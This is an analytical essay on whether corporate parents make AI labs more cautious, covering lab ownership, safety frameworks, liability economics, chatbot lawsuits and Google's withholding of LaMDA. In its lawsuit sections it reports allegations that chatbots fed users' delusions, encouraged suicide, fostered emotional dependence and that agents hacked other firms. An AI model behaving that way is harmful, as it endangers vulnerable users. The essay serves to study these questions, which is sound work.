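# Do corporate parents make AI labs more cautious or less?

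## Which AI labs have a corporate parent, and how can caution be measured?

Some of the labs that build the most capable AI models belong to larger companies. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, which also owns Google Search and YouTube. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alibaba each run an AI lab alongside older and larger businesses, and xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, has belonged to the rocket company SpaceX since February 2026. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have no corporate parent.

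People disagree about whether a rich corporate parent makes an AI lab more careful with risky models. Some argue that a company with a famous brand and a lot of money holds its lab back because it has more to lose from a bad release. They usually cite Google, which demonstrated its LaMDA chatbot in 2021 but then kept it from the public. Others argue that a company with a business to defend rushes its lab as soon as a rival appears. They usually cite Google too, in the months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Choosing between these views requires deciding which labs have such a parent and what counts as caution.

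### Ownership, investment and supply

A corporate parent is a company that owns or controls an AI lab and also runs other businesses. A subsidiary lab is one that a corporate parent controls, whether it is a separate legal company or an internal division. An independent lab is one that no other operating company controls, even if large companies hold shares in it.

Control here means the power to choose a company's directors, and through them to replace its executives, set its budget and overrule its release decisions. A minority investment does not bring that power. Amazon and Google are each the parent of one lab and an investor in a rival, Anthropic, but neither chooses Anthropic's board.

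Selling a lab its computing power does not give the seller control either, though it can give it leverage. According to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026), SpaceX has a contract to supply Anthropic with computing for $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, which is about four-fifths of SpaceX's total revenue in 2025. SpaceX has no vote on when Anthropic releases a model. It could in principle put pressure on Anthropic, a competitor of xAI, by withholding the computing power, but it would lose an enormous customer.

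Ownership of the main developers stood as follows in December 2026, with dates beside the figures that companies publish only from time to time.

| Developer | Owner | Who controls the votes | Publicly traded? | Kind of lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, through Google | Larry Page 27.4%, Sergey Brin 25.3% (April 2026) | Yes | Subsidiary |
| Meta's AI division | Meta | Mark Zuckerberg 60.8% (April 2026) | Yes | Subsidiary |
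| xAI | SpaceX | Elon Musk, about 82.4% after the share offering (June 2026 prospectus) | SpaceX applied in 2026 to list on Nasdaq | Subsidiary |
| Microsoft AI | Microsoft | No majority holder | Yes | Subsidiary |
| Amazon's AI division | Amazon | No majority holder; Jeff Bezos is the largest individual shareholder | Yes | Subsidiary |
| Qwen | Alibaba | No majority holder; a partnership of senior managers nominates most directors | Yes | Subsidiary |
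| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation 26%, Microsoft about 27%, employees and other investors 47% (October 2025) | The Foundation appoints the whole board | No | Independent |
| Anthropic | Founders, employees, investors and public shareholders | A trust elects most directors; the founders hold 50.1% of most other votes | Yes, since November 2026 | Independent |
| Mistral | Founders and investors, with the chip-equipment maker ASML at about 11% (September 2025) | No outside company has a majority | No | Independent |
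| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, co-founder of the hedge fund High-Flyer | Liang | No | Borderline |
| Z.ai | Founders, investors and public shareholders | No single majority holder | Yes, in Hong Kong | Independent |

Because Mistral and DeepSeek are private companies, they do not regularly disclose their shareholders, so outsiders know less about who owns them and may learn of changes late.

Some parents are controlled by one or two people, unlike the widely held corporation that the argument about brands and fortunes brings to mind. Google's founders, Page and Brin, together have 52.7% of the votes at Alphabet, according to its *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), but their 748 million shares make up only about 11% of the voting stock. Each Class B share carries ten votes and each Class A share one, and the two men own nearly nine-tenths of the Class B shares. Meta's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026)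 reports that Zuckerberg alone has 60.8% of the votes, with between 13% and 14% of the shares. Musk's position at SpaceX is stronger still, because holders of its Class B stock also elect a majority of the board as a separate class, under the terms in *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share offering.

Nasdaq calls a company with one majority holder a "controlled company" and exempts it from the rule that most directors be independent. Meta has kept a majority of independent directors anyway. SpaceX told investors it planned to use exemptions for controlled companies.

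At three of the six subsidiary labs, then, what "the parent" has to lose is largely what one or two founders have to lose. Outside shareholders who fear a scandal can sell, and a falling share price costs the founders a lot of money, but these shareholders cannot outvote the founders. Directors at Microsoft and Amazon have more reason to listen to the large investment funds.

### The hard cases

LaMDA came out of Google's own research division. DeepMind, the London lab Google bought in 2014, was then a separate company and did not merge with Google Research's Brain team until April 2023 (Google DeepMind, 2023). When Google withheld LaMDA, therefore, managers were deciding what to do with their own staff's work, not overruling a subsidiary company. The episode is still relevant to corporate parents, since an internal division counts as a subsidiary lab and Google's brand was at risk either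 way. But it is poor evidence about what happens when a lab with its own leadership and legal identity disagrees with its parent.

Microsoft is a large shareholder in OpenAI but not its parent. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, Microsoft held roughly 27% of the for-profit company, OpenAI Group, after a reorganisation in October 2025, and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation held 26%. Share sales since then may have changed both figures. The Foundation controls OpenAI Group because it alone appoints the directors and can replace them at any time. But the Foundation is a charity with no separate commercial business to protect, so the arguments about corporate parents do not apply to it.

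OpenAI's shares do not trade publicly. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Fortune that the company would not rush to list (Estrada, September 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the expected date. A listing would bring in outside shareholders without giving OpenAI a parent. Anthropic has already taken that step. Under its dual-class share structure, the trustees who elect most of its directors may not directly hold company stock (*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*, Fortune, October 2026).

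Whether DeepSeek has a corporate parent depends on how ownership is defined. Liang founded it in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund he had helped to start. DeepSeek is a subsidiary if High-Flyer is its owner in substance, but a sister company with no parent if what counts is that Liang controls both. The choice doesn't matter much here, because neither of the two views about parents applies well to a hedge fund. High-Flyer trades securities and has no search engine or office software that a chatbot's mistakes could discredit or a rival's chatbot could replace.

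xAI has changed category. It bought the social network X in March 2025, which gave it a second business but no parent, and SpaceX acquired the combined company the following February. SpaceX accounted for both deals as transactions between companies under common control, Musk's. Comparing xAI before and after the SpaceX merger thus keeps the same person in charge and changes the businesses around the lab, which is a narrower test of a parent's influence than a sale to strangers would be.

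### Frameworks, thresholds and pauses

Much of the evidence about caution comes from documents that the labs write themselves. One kind is the safety framework, a developer's published rules for testing its most capable models and deciding what safeguards they need. The developer lists ways a model could contribute to a disaster, such as helping an untrained person make a biological weapon. For each danger, it sets a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability that requires stronger safeguards. Staff test new models against these thresholds. The developer can release a model that stays below them with ordinary precautions. If a model reaches a threshold, the developer must add protection, such as filters that block dangerous answers or tighter security to prevent theft of the trained model.

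A pause commitment is a developer's promise to stop developing or releasing a model if it crosses the threshold before adequate safeguards are in place.

How much such rules constrain a lab depends on their wording. If a framework sets its threshold at "significant help" to a novice, two people can read the same test results and disagree about whether the model has reached it, and the one with a launch date to meet can decide that it hasn't. A threshold defined as a score on a specified test would leave less room for judgment, though someone would still have to choose the score.

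The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, had a panel of seven outside experts grade nine developers for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published frameworks, but these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai had published none, and the panel urged Mistral to publish a full one. Both the labs that had published frameworks and those that hadn't included some with corporate parents and some without. The panel also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Some did so through a competitor clause, which lets a developer weigh or relax safeguards in light of what rivals have released.

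### Three ways to measure caution

The most visible measure of a lab's caution is when it releases a model and to how many people. A lab can keep a model for its own staff, give a few testers access, sell access to software developers, open it to everyone, or publish the model's files for anyone to download. A staged release moves through some of these steps in order, so that the lab can catch problems while few people are exposed to them. Publishing the files is the only step a lab cannot reverse. Keeping a model in-house also carries risk, and the Future of Life Institute index recommends that OpenAI assess the dangers of internal use before its staff adopt a model widely, rather than afterwards as it does now.

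The second measure is a lab's written commitments. These are easy to compare across companies and hard to deny later, but they also take little effort to write. The index's reviewers found that leaders' reassuring statements at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI were at odds with the companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation, and concluded that stated commitments were an unreliable guide to practice. Revisions are more informative than first drafts because they can show whether a lab keeps a promise when doing so would delay a product. A promise dropped at that point probably never constrained the lab much.

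The third measure is what happens when safety staff and business leaders disagree. This is the closest to the question about parents, because a parent has to settle such disagreements to restrain or hurry its lab. OpenAI's leadership can override its internal Safety Advisory Group, a power the index's reviewers want removed. The Foundation sits above the leadership and can halt the release of a model, according to the *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that followed the reorganisation closely. That is a real power on paper, but seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the board of OpenAI Group under the new structure, so most of the people checking the company were also running it or overseeing its business. At Google DeepMind, the index's reviewers could not tell which internal body, if any, could stop a release without the agreement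 of top executives. At xAI, they found no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about release.

Disputes over safety are much harder to observe than rules. Most become public because somebody leaves and talks, or because a court or a reporter obtains the emails. People who lost the argument have more reason to talk than people who won it, so the public record probably overrepresents disputes that safety staff lost. Companies can also keep former employees from talking. The index criticises Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids a former employee to speak ill of the company. A lab with no known disputes may therefore have had few, or may have kept them private.

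Release dates have a different weakness, because a release can be late for reasons other than caution. The model may be bad. A chatbot that invents facts embarrasses a company before it endangers anyone, so holding it back for another year of work is ordinary quality control. The model may cost too much to run for millions of users. The company may be slow because a dozen departments must each approve a launch and no one has the authority to hurry them. When Google formed Google DeepMind, its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told staff they needed to work faster and simplify how they made decisions, which suggests he thought slowness had been part of the problem. An established firm may also have less incentive to launch a product that would take sales from its existing ones. Economists call this the replacement effect, and outsiders can't distinguish the delay it causes from caution.

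A delayed release is evidence of caution if people inside the company held the model back because of the harm it might do, and stronger evidence if they spent the time testing or fixing it. Records from before the release are better evidence than explanations given afterwards, when a company can describe any delay as responsible. The reason the delay ended also matters. If a company calls a model unready for two years and then releases something much like it within weeks of a rival's launch, either it set caution aside to compete or caution was never the main reason for the wait.

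## Why would a parent's reputation and legal liability hold a lab back?

A bad chatbot can hurt a corporate parent in two ways. Customers may distrust the parent's other products, and people the chatbot harms can sue a company that has the money to pay. Economists analysed both pressures in the 1980s, in work on brand names and on accidents, and showed when they fail. Legal pressure can fail completely if the parent keeps its lab in a separate company.

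### Sharing a brand

People often can't judge a new product until they have used it, so they go by the name on it. Wernerfelt (1988), in *Umbrella Branding as a Signal of New Product Quality*, modelled a company that already sells one product and can launch a second under the same name or a different one. If the new product turns out to be bad, buyers may conclude that both products are bad if they share a name, but can still believe that one of the two is good if the names differ. Sharing the name therefore puts the old product's reputation at risk, so buyers can treat a shared name as a sign of quality, as long as that reputation is valuable enough to the company.

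Reputation spillover is the harm that one product's failure does to a company's other products. Rasmusen (2016) describes research which found that when a new product sold under an established brand's name failed, existing customers bought less of the brand.

A chatbot fits the model well, because nobody can tell from an advertisement whether it will make things up. Google also answers questions through its search engine, so false answers from a chatbot under Google's name give people a reason to doubt its search results too. A start-up whose first product is a chatbot has no older product to damage and few customers to lose at launch.

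The pressure depends on how closely buyers connect the two products. A company that hires SpaceX to launch a satellite learns very little about rockets from a false answer by Grok. A parent can also deliberately weaken the connection by giving a risky product a new name or leaving it to a partner. To protect a valuable brand, a company may therefore withhold a chatbot it has doubts about, or merely release it under a different name.

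Some dangers also threaten a brand more than others. Users notice quickly when a chatbot insults them or gets a fact wrong. But if a model helps someone plan a cyberattack, that user has no reason to complain, and the victims may never learn which model he used. Concern for the brand is therefore likely to make a company more careful about embarrassing answers than about the dangerous abilities that safety frameworks cover.

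### Firms that cannot pay

A judgment-proof firm is one whose assets are too small to pay for the harm it might cause. Liability deters such a firm less, because it knows a court can't collect money it doesn't have. Shavell (1986) pointed out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that leaves him liable for $100,000 exactly like one that leaves him liable for $30,000.

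Suppose a product has a 2% chance of causing harm of 1,000, and spending 6 on testing would cut the chance to 1%. The expected harm, which is the chance multiplied by the size, falls from 20 to 10, so society gains 10 from testing that costs 6. Whether the firm gains depends on how much a court could take from it. The figures below assume strict liability, under which a firm pays for any harm its product causes, however careful it was.

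| What the firm can pay | Expected damages without testing | Expected damages with testing | Saving from testing | Worth spending 6? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or more | 20 | 10 | 10 | Yes |
| 600 | 12 | 6 | 6 | Makes no difference |
| 300 | 6 | 3 | 3 | No |

The firm with 300 faces the same danger as the rich firm and would pay the same for testing. It skips the testing because most of the benefit, 7 out of 10, would go to the victims.

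Courts often apply a negligence rule instead, under which a firm pays only if it was careless. Testing then frees the firm from liability, whereas under strict liability it only halved the chance of having to pay. The firm with 300 can now spend 6 on testing or face a 2% chance of losing 300, which is an expected loss of 6, so it could go either way, and any richer firm will test. The negligence rule has lowered the wealth at which a firm starts to take care from 600 to 300. Shavell proves the general version of this result, which assumes that firms know what a court will count as careful. Nobody has settled that for new AI models, and a lab that isn't sure its testing would satisfy a judge gets less protection from doing it.

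The same arithmetic applies to the decision to launch at all. Suppose the product would earn 10. Under strict liability, a rich firm would pay at least 16 to launch, 6 for testing and 10 in expected damages, so it doesn't launch. The firm with 300 skips the testing, expects to pay 6 in damages, and launches. Shavell's example is an electricity company with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

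Under a negligence rule, however, the rich firm launches too. It spends 6 on testing, owes nothing if an accident happens anyway, and gains 4, although the remaining danger makes the launch a net loss for society. Fear of lawsuits should therefore make a rich company test more, but it should make the company withhold a tested product only if courts would hold it liable even after proper testing.

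Insurance could in principle substitute for wealth. But a firm with few assets has little reason to buy it, since much of the premium would cover losses that the firm would never have paid. In Shavell's example of $30,000 in assets and $100,000 in liability, 70% of the premium would cover such losses. A government could make insurance compulsory, which improves safety if the insurer can see how careful the firm is and charge accordingly. If it can't, a fully insured firm has no financial reason to take any care, and the result may be worse than no insurance. An insurer covering an AI lab would have to judge whether the lab had tested its models properly, which outside experts already struggle to do.

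### A rich parent and a poor subsidiary

Now suppose a parent worth 100,000 owns the firm worth 300. If courts can make the parent pay for the subsidiary's accidents, testing saves the parent 10, so it will insist on testing. But limited liability normally prevents courts from doing this, because owners, including parent companies, can lose no more than they invested in a company. If the loss is limited to the subsidiary's 300, testing again saves only 3, and the subsidiary of a rich parent behaves just like a poor start-up.

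Courts can set aside limited liability ("piercing the corporate veil"), but they rarely have grounds to. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida set out the state's test. A plaintiff must show more than ownership and control. The owner must have dominated the company so completely that it had no real independent existence and used it for a fraudulent or improper purpose, and that use must have caused the injury.

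The liability shield protects a parent only if the lab is a separate company. An internal division has no separate assets or legal identity, so someone harmed by the AI divisions at Meta or Amazon can sue the whole business. When a parent buys an existing company, as SpaceX bought xAI, the lab may keep its own legal identity, which gives the parent some protection. Two equally wealthy parents with complete control of their labs can therefore face quite different losses from the same accident, depending on each lab's legal form.

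Evidence that the shield changes behaviour comes from US law on toxic waste. The 1980 Superfund law makes the owners and operators of polluted sites pay to clean them up, at an average cost of $43 million for a site on the government's priority list. When the subsidiary that ran a site went bankrupt, the government often tried to charge its parent, but federal appeals courts disagreed about when the parent was liable. Some held it liable if it controlled the subsidiary, or merely had the ability to, while others required the government to pierce the corporate veil.

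In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests. A parent is now liable only if the government can pierce the corporate veil or if the parent itself ran the polluting facility. Appointing the subsidiary's directors and approving its budget count as normal supervision. The ruling immediately gave parents protection in parts of the country where courts had used a broad test, but changed little where courts already used the narrow one.

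Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used that difference to measure the protection's effect. Using plants' reports of toxic emissions from 1994 to 2003, they compared the change in emissions in regions where the ruling mattered with the change where it didn't, to remove nationwide trends. They also compared plants that belonged to the same parent, and plants that used the same chemicals, so differences between clean and dirty companies or industries can't explain the result. The sample covered 6,953 parents with an average of 2.8 plants each.

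Over the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection released about 5–9% more toxic chemicals into the ground than other plants did, apparently because they spent less on prevention. Measures such as modifying equipment to produce less waste fell by 15–17%, while Akey and Appel found no detectable change in production or employment that could account for the extra pollution. The increase came mainly from less solvent subsidiaries, where the parent's protection is most likely to matter because the subsidiary is most likely to run out of money. Investors also seem to have recognized the ruling's value, as shares in the most exposed parents gained about 1% more than expected around the oral arguments.

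The pattern closely fits Shavell's theory, and there is no obvious reason it would hold for chemicals but not for software. If a parent has less to lose from a subsidiary's accidents, the subsidiary will probably spend less on avoiding them. A company that moved its AI lab into a thinly funded subsidiary would therefore deserve suspicion.

The study does not support other parts of the argument about AI. Akey and Appel compared better-protected parents with worse-protected ones, so their results cannot show whether a subsidiary is more careful than a firm with no parent. They also measured routine releases of waste, which plants report every year, whereas the greatest worry about AI is a rare disaster that may give no warning. The 5–9% change was modest, and it came disproportionately from parents that were close to financial distress or already had environmental debts, a description that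 fits Alphabet poorly.

Blame is harder to assign for harm from a chatbot than for pollution from a landfill. Superfund sets out which parties must pay, and inspectors can identify the chemicals in the soil. In *Garcia*, the defendants argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech and that the app was not a product under product liability law. As long as such defences might succeed, even a company that could pay in full will expect to pay less than the harm it causes. In the example, a rich firm that thought victims had an even chance of winning would expect testing to save it 5 rather than 10, so it would skip the testing.

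### Google and Character.AI

*Garcia* also shows how a court can reach a rich company that owns no part of the firm accused of the harm. Character.AI is a start-up whose app lets people talk with chatbots that play fictional characters. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded it in 2021, after Google refused to release a chatbot they had built there. In 2023 Google supplied Character.AI with cloud computing and received a convertible note, a loan the lender can turn into shares.

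On 2 August 2024 Character.AI announced a $2.7 billion deal with Google. Google licensed Character.AI's language model, rehired the two founders along with several key employees, and gave up the note. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Shazeer went on to co-lead Gemini, Google's main AI model. Google told reporters that it had no ownership stake in the start-up, according to TechSpot's *Court lets mother sue Google, Character.ai over Daenerys Targaryen chatbot's role*. Google was therefore never Character.AI's corporate parent. It had obtained the people and the technology, while Character.AI kept the app and responsibility for its users.

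In February 2024, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III died by suicide after months of intense conversations with Character.AI's chatbots. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the start-up, its founders, Google and Alphabet. She later dropped Alphabet from the case, which made little difference to the damages she could collect because Google could pay them by itself. Her son died five months before Google's licensing deal with Character.AI, so her claims against Google depended largely on the help it had given the start-up earlier.

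Google asked the court to dismiss those claims, saying it had neither made nor distributed the app and was only an investor and a supplier of services. The judge refused in May 2025. A court must assume at that stage that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling established only that Google could be liable if Garcia proved them.

Garcia had two ways to hold Google liable without piercing the corporate veil. One was to treat Google as the maker of a defective component. The judge said it would not be enough if Character.AI had merely used technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public. But Garcia alleged that engineers first built the app's underlying model at Google, and that the app could not have existed without Google's chips and cloud services. If so, Google had played a substantial part in building the product.

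The other was to show that Google had aided and abetted the start-up's wrongdoing. This requires actual knowledge of the wrong, not just carelessness in not knowing. Garcia pointed to internal reports in which Google employees had warned that people might read too much meaning into a chatbot's words. The judge found that these warnings, if proved, could support the inference that Google knew Character.AI was distributing a defective product. Garcia also had to show that Google had substantially helped the start-up. The judge accepted that Google had tailored its cloud services to the start-up's needs, which made them different from a website that anyone can use.

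This reasoning should worry corporate parents, because many supply their labs with chips, money, research and senior staff. A victim may be able to sue such a parent for its own contribution, even where limited liability protects it as an owner. *Bestfoods* similarly kept parents liable for facilities they run themselves.

Using internal warnings as evidence can also discourage companies from recording them. A company is safer in court if it acts on its researchers' written warnings, but it is also safer if they never write them down. A rich company that fears lawsuits may therefore do more safety research, or may do the research and keep fewer records. Google might still have won despite the warnings. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that the judge could not yet consider whether Google or Character.AI had fixed the problems after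 2021, and that such evidence might have changed the outcome later in the case.

No court decided that question. In January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's suit, and Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that they settled four other cases. The companies did not admit liability or disclose the terms, so the public does not know how much Google paid, if anything. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or ask to reopen the case.

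The case is mixed evidence for the view that wealth makes a company cautious. Google's wealth and its old research exposed it to claims over a product it had never sold. Despite that exposure, Google supplied Character.AI in 2023 and paid for its technology in 2024. Garcia alleged that the founders had set up the start-up partly to get around Google's safety rules while protecting Google's brand. Google denies any role in designing or managing the app, and the settlement left the allegation unproved. If the allegation is true, concern for Google's brand led to a risky chatbot being released under another company's name rather than kept from the public.

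The one identifiable change in conduct came from the start-up, Character.AI, which said in October 2025 that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats. It was facing a growing number of lawsuits and a Federal Trade Commission investigation. The company had substantial funds by then, having raised $193 million in 2023 and made the deal with Google. Still, liability seems to have changed the conduct of a company with no parent.

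### Suits against Google and OpenAI

Google has since faced lawsuits over its own AI. In March 2026 the father of Jonathan Gavalas sued it for wrongful death and product liability. He claims that Gemini drew his 36-year-old son into delusions, sent him to stage a "catastrophic accident" near Miami's airport, and led him to kill himself (O'Brien, 2026). He also alleges that Google designed Gemini to make users emotionally dependent in order to dominate the market (Jones, 2026, *A new lawsuit claims Gemini assisted in suicide*). Engadget's *Gemini encouraged a man to commit suicide* describes the case as the first wrongful-death suit to name Gemini. In July a court also refused to dismiss a defamation case by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by Google's AI (Claims Journal, 2026, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*).

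OpenAI faces many more cases. Private plaintiffs had brought dozens by October 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), which summarises reporting by the newsletter Platformer. The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, says ChatGPT acted as his "suicide coach"; OpenAI denies that its product was responsible for his death. In another case, brought in December 2025, the plaintiffs say ChatGPT deepened a man's delusions before he killed someone else and himself. They sued Microsoft as well as OpenAI (Fortune, 2026), much as Garcia had sued Google as well as Character.AI.

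Governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026 and British Columbia in September. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that these states had coordinated, shared lawyers and used long identical passages. A newsletter reported a suit by Texas later that month (Newsroom America, *Texas Lawsuit Against OpenAI Could Serve as Template for AI Litigation*, 2026).

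The eight states are suing OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it misled people about ChatGPT's safety while the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, fed delusions and encouraged some users to harm themselves or others. They also accuse the company of creating AI agents that hacked into other firms, and Idaho's complaint even refers to a "plausible threat of civilizational collapse" (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children and would keep improving them. Its spokesperson said it wanted to work with the states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company" (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026).

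These numbers don't show that Google's parent made it the more careful company. The states say that ChatGPT has nearly half of the American market, and a chatbot with more users will produce more victims even if it is no more dangerous. Plaintiffs' lawyers who have prepared one case against a company can also reuse the work in the next. A fair comparison would need the rate of serious harm per user, which neither company publishes. Both companies are also accused of making their chatbots emotionally compelling for commercial gain, Google in the Gavalas complaint and OpenAI by the states.

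Wealth did not obviously keep other technology companies out of this kind of trouble. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over harm to children on Facebook and Instagram. For years Meta had been rich enough to pay such a sum, and the states still found grounds to sue. It probably didn't expect to pay so much. Managers at a large company may care less about the size of a possible penalty than about how likely they think it is and how soon it would come.

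Besides money, the states have asked for court orders that would make OpenAI change how ChatGPT works, and some want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models' aims match human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). The judgment-proof problem weakens the threat of damages, but a lab that couldn't pay damages would still have to obey such an order.

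### Rich labs and unpayable harms

The contrast between a wealthy parent and a start-up with nothing to lose described the industry better in 2021 than it does now. Anthropic's computing contract with SpaceX costs it nearly as much each year as Meta's entire settlement. A company that can sign such a contract can pay the damages in a wrongful-death suit, so it belongs in the top row of the earlier table. The states that sued OpenAI evidently thought it was worth suing. For harms on the scale of the present lawsuits, small AI companies are judgment-proof, but the leading independent labs, like the subsidiaries, are not.

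Reputation has changed in the same way. ChatGPT was a new name in 2022, and no earlier product had carried it. When OpenAI releases a model under that name today, it risks losing the chatbot's existing users. An independent lab can now have a brand that works as Wernerfelt's deposit.

Some difference remains, because the accident that creates a lab's debts may also wipe out its wealth. If a disaster drove customers away from AI, an independent lab would lose its income and much of its market value just as the claims arrived, while Alphabet could still pay from its advertising revenue. But such a disaster could also destroy the independent lab, which gives its founders and staff a strong reason to avoid one whether or not the victims ever collect. It is hard to know which effect is larger.

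For the worst harms, parents are judgment-proof too. If the possible harm in the earlier example rose from 1,000 to 1,000,000, and the cost of halving its 2% chance rose from 6 to 600, spending the 600 would save society 10,000 on average. Under strict liability, it would save a parent worth 20,000 only 200 and a start-up worth 300 only 3, so neither would spend it. A negligence rule wouldn't persuade them either, because even the parent's expected loss from doing nothing is just 400. The parent would pay for some cheaper precautions that the start-up would refuse, but it would still spend far less than the danger justifies.

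A pandemic that began with help from an AI model could cost more than any company is worth and more than any insurer could cover. For dangers that exceed a firm's assets, Shavell discusses direct safety regulation, which makes the firm take precautions before anyone is hurt. Regulation depends on officials knowing which precautions to require, and it doesn't stop a firm that follows every rule but still should not have gone ahead. The states' demand for proof of safety before OpenAI builds self-improving models goes further, because it would let a court prevent the activity itself.

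## Why did Google keep LaMDA from the public?

By January 2020, almost three years before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Google had a chatbot that could hold a decent conversation. Its developers repeatedly asked to let outsiders use it, but executives refused or allowed much less than the developers wanted. The fullest account of these refusals is a March 2023 Wall Street Journal article based on interviews with current and former employees. Fox Business also published it as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*.

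### From Meena to AI Test Kitchen

Daniel De Freitas, then an engineer at YouTube, began the chatbot as a side project around 2018, when it was called Meena. Google researchers Adiwardana and Luong (2020) compared it with people in *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*. Crowdworkers judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation, since a reply like "I don't know" makes sense almost anywhere. Meena averaged 79% on the two measures, and people averaged 86%. The researchers wrote that Google would not release a demonstration to outsiders because it was hard to make such models safe and unbiased, but that it might share the model itself in the coming months to help other researchers.

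Meena's developers wanted at least a limited release, like that of OpenAI's GPT-2 model. Google's leaders refused on the grounds that the chatbot did not meet the company's AI Principles on safety and fairness, according to Gaurav Nemade, Meena's first product manager. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had announced the principles in 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract to identify drone targets with AI. *Understanding the world through language* (Ghahramani, 2022) summarises them as commitments to avoid bias, test rigorously for safety, protect privacy and make Google's technology accountable to people. These goals are too general to establish how many offensive replies are too many, so the executives had a lot of room for judgment.

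Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the Transformer, the design behind most modern language models, then joined the project. The team gave the chatbot more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA. From 2020, Shazeer and De Freitas tried to get it into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month for tasks such as checking the weather. The Assistant team experimented with using LaMDA to answer users' questions, but executives would not allow a public demonstration.

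The public first saw LaMDA in May 2021, when Pichai played two recorded conversations at Google's annual conference. LaMDA answered questions as the dwarf planet Pluto in one and as a paper airplane in the other. Researchers had prepared the recordings only days earlier, after a last-minute demonstration for Pichai. In Google's announcement, *LaMDA*, two vice presidents wrote that the most important question about any of the company's technologies was whether it followed the AI Principles. No product used LaMDA yet, though 9to5Google reported that Google eventually wanted it in Assistant, Search and its office software.

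Shazeer and De Freitas were frustrated and prepared to leave. Pichai asked them to stay and keep working on LaMDA, but he would not promise to release it. They left in late 2021 and set up the company behind Character.AI that November.

Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had talked to LaMDA and concluded that it was sentient, told the Journal that Google had considered releasing a version at its May 2022 conference. He said the company dropped the idea when his conclusions caused controversy internally. No other source has confirmed this. Lemoine went public in June, saying that LaMDA could think and feel like a child of seven to nine. Fortune (2022) reported that Google put him on leave and fired him in July for breaking its security policies.

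At the conference, Google did announce AI Test Kitchen, an app for trying out LaMDA under tight restrictions. Thousands of employees had already used the model. According to Quartz, the next users would be academics, researchers and policymakers invited by Google. The company began admitting small groups of Americans on 25 August 2022 (SiliconANGLE's *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app* (2022)). Users could not chat freely with LaMDA, but they could try three demonstrations described in *Aussies, join us in the AI Test Kitchen* (Chung, 2022). In the first, they named a place and explored it in imagination. In the second, they named a goal and got a list of steps towards it. The third was an open-ended conversation about dogs, in which LaMDA was supposed to return to the subject whatever the user said.

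OpenAI launched ChatGPT, with no such limits on its subject matter, that November. Within days James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, spoke of the technology's "extraordinary range of risks and challenges" (Robison (2022), in *Google SVP says A.I. breakthroughs are accelerating*). At a staff meeting in December, employees asked whether Google had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, the head of AI, replied that wrong answers carried much more "reputational risk" for Google, which was therefore moving "more conservatively than a small startup". CNBC obtained these remarks, and Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast* (2022) reproduces part of its report. According to Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots*, Dean and Pichai worried that a chatbot's mistakes would make people doubt Google's more trusted products. The people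 responsible for the decision were thus describing the reputation spillover that Wernerfelt's model predicts.

Pichai refused to promise a release in 2021 and defended the delay in 2022. He ran Alphabet as well as Google, so the caution had support at the top of the parent company. The public record does not identify the executives who turned down Meena or the Assistant demonstration.

### What the witnesses had to gain

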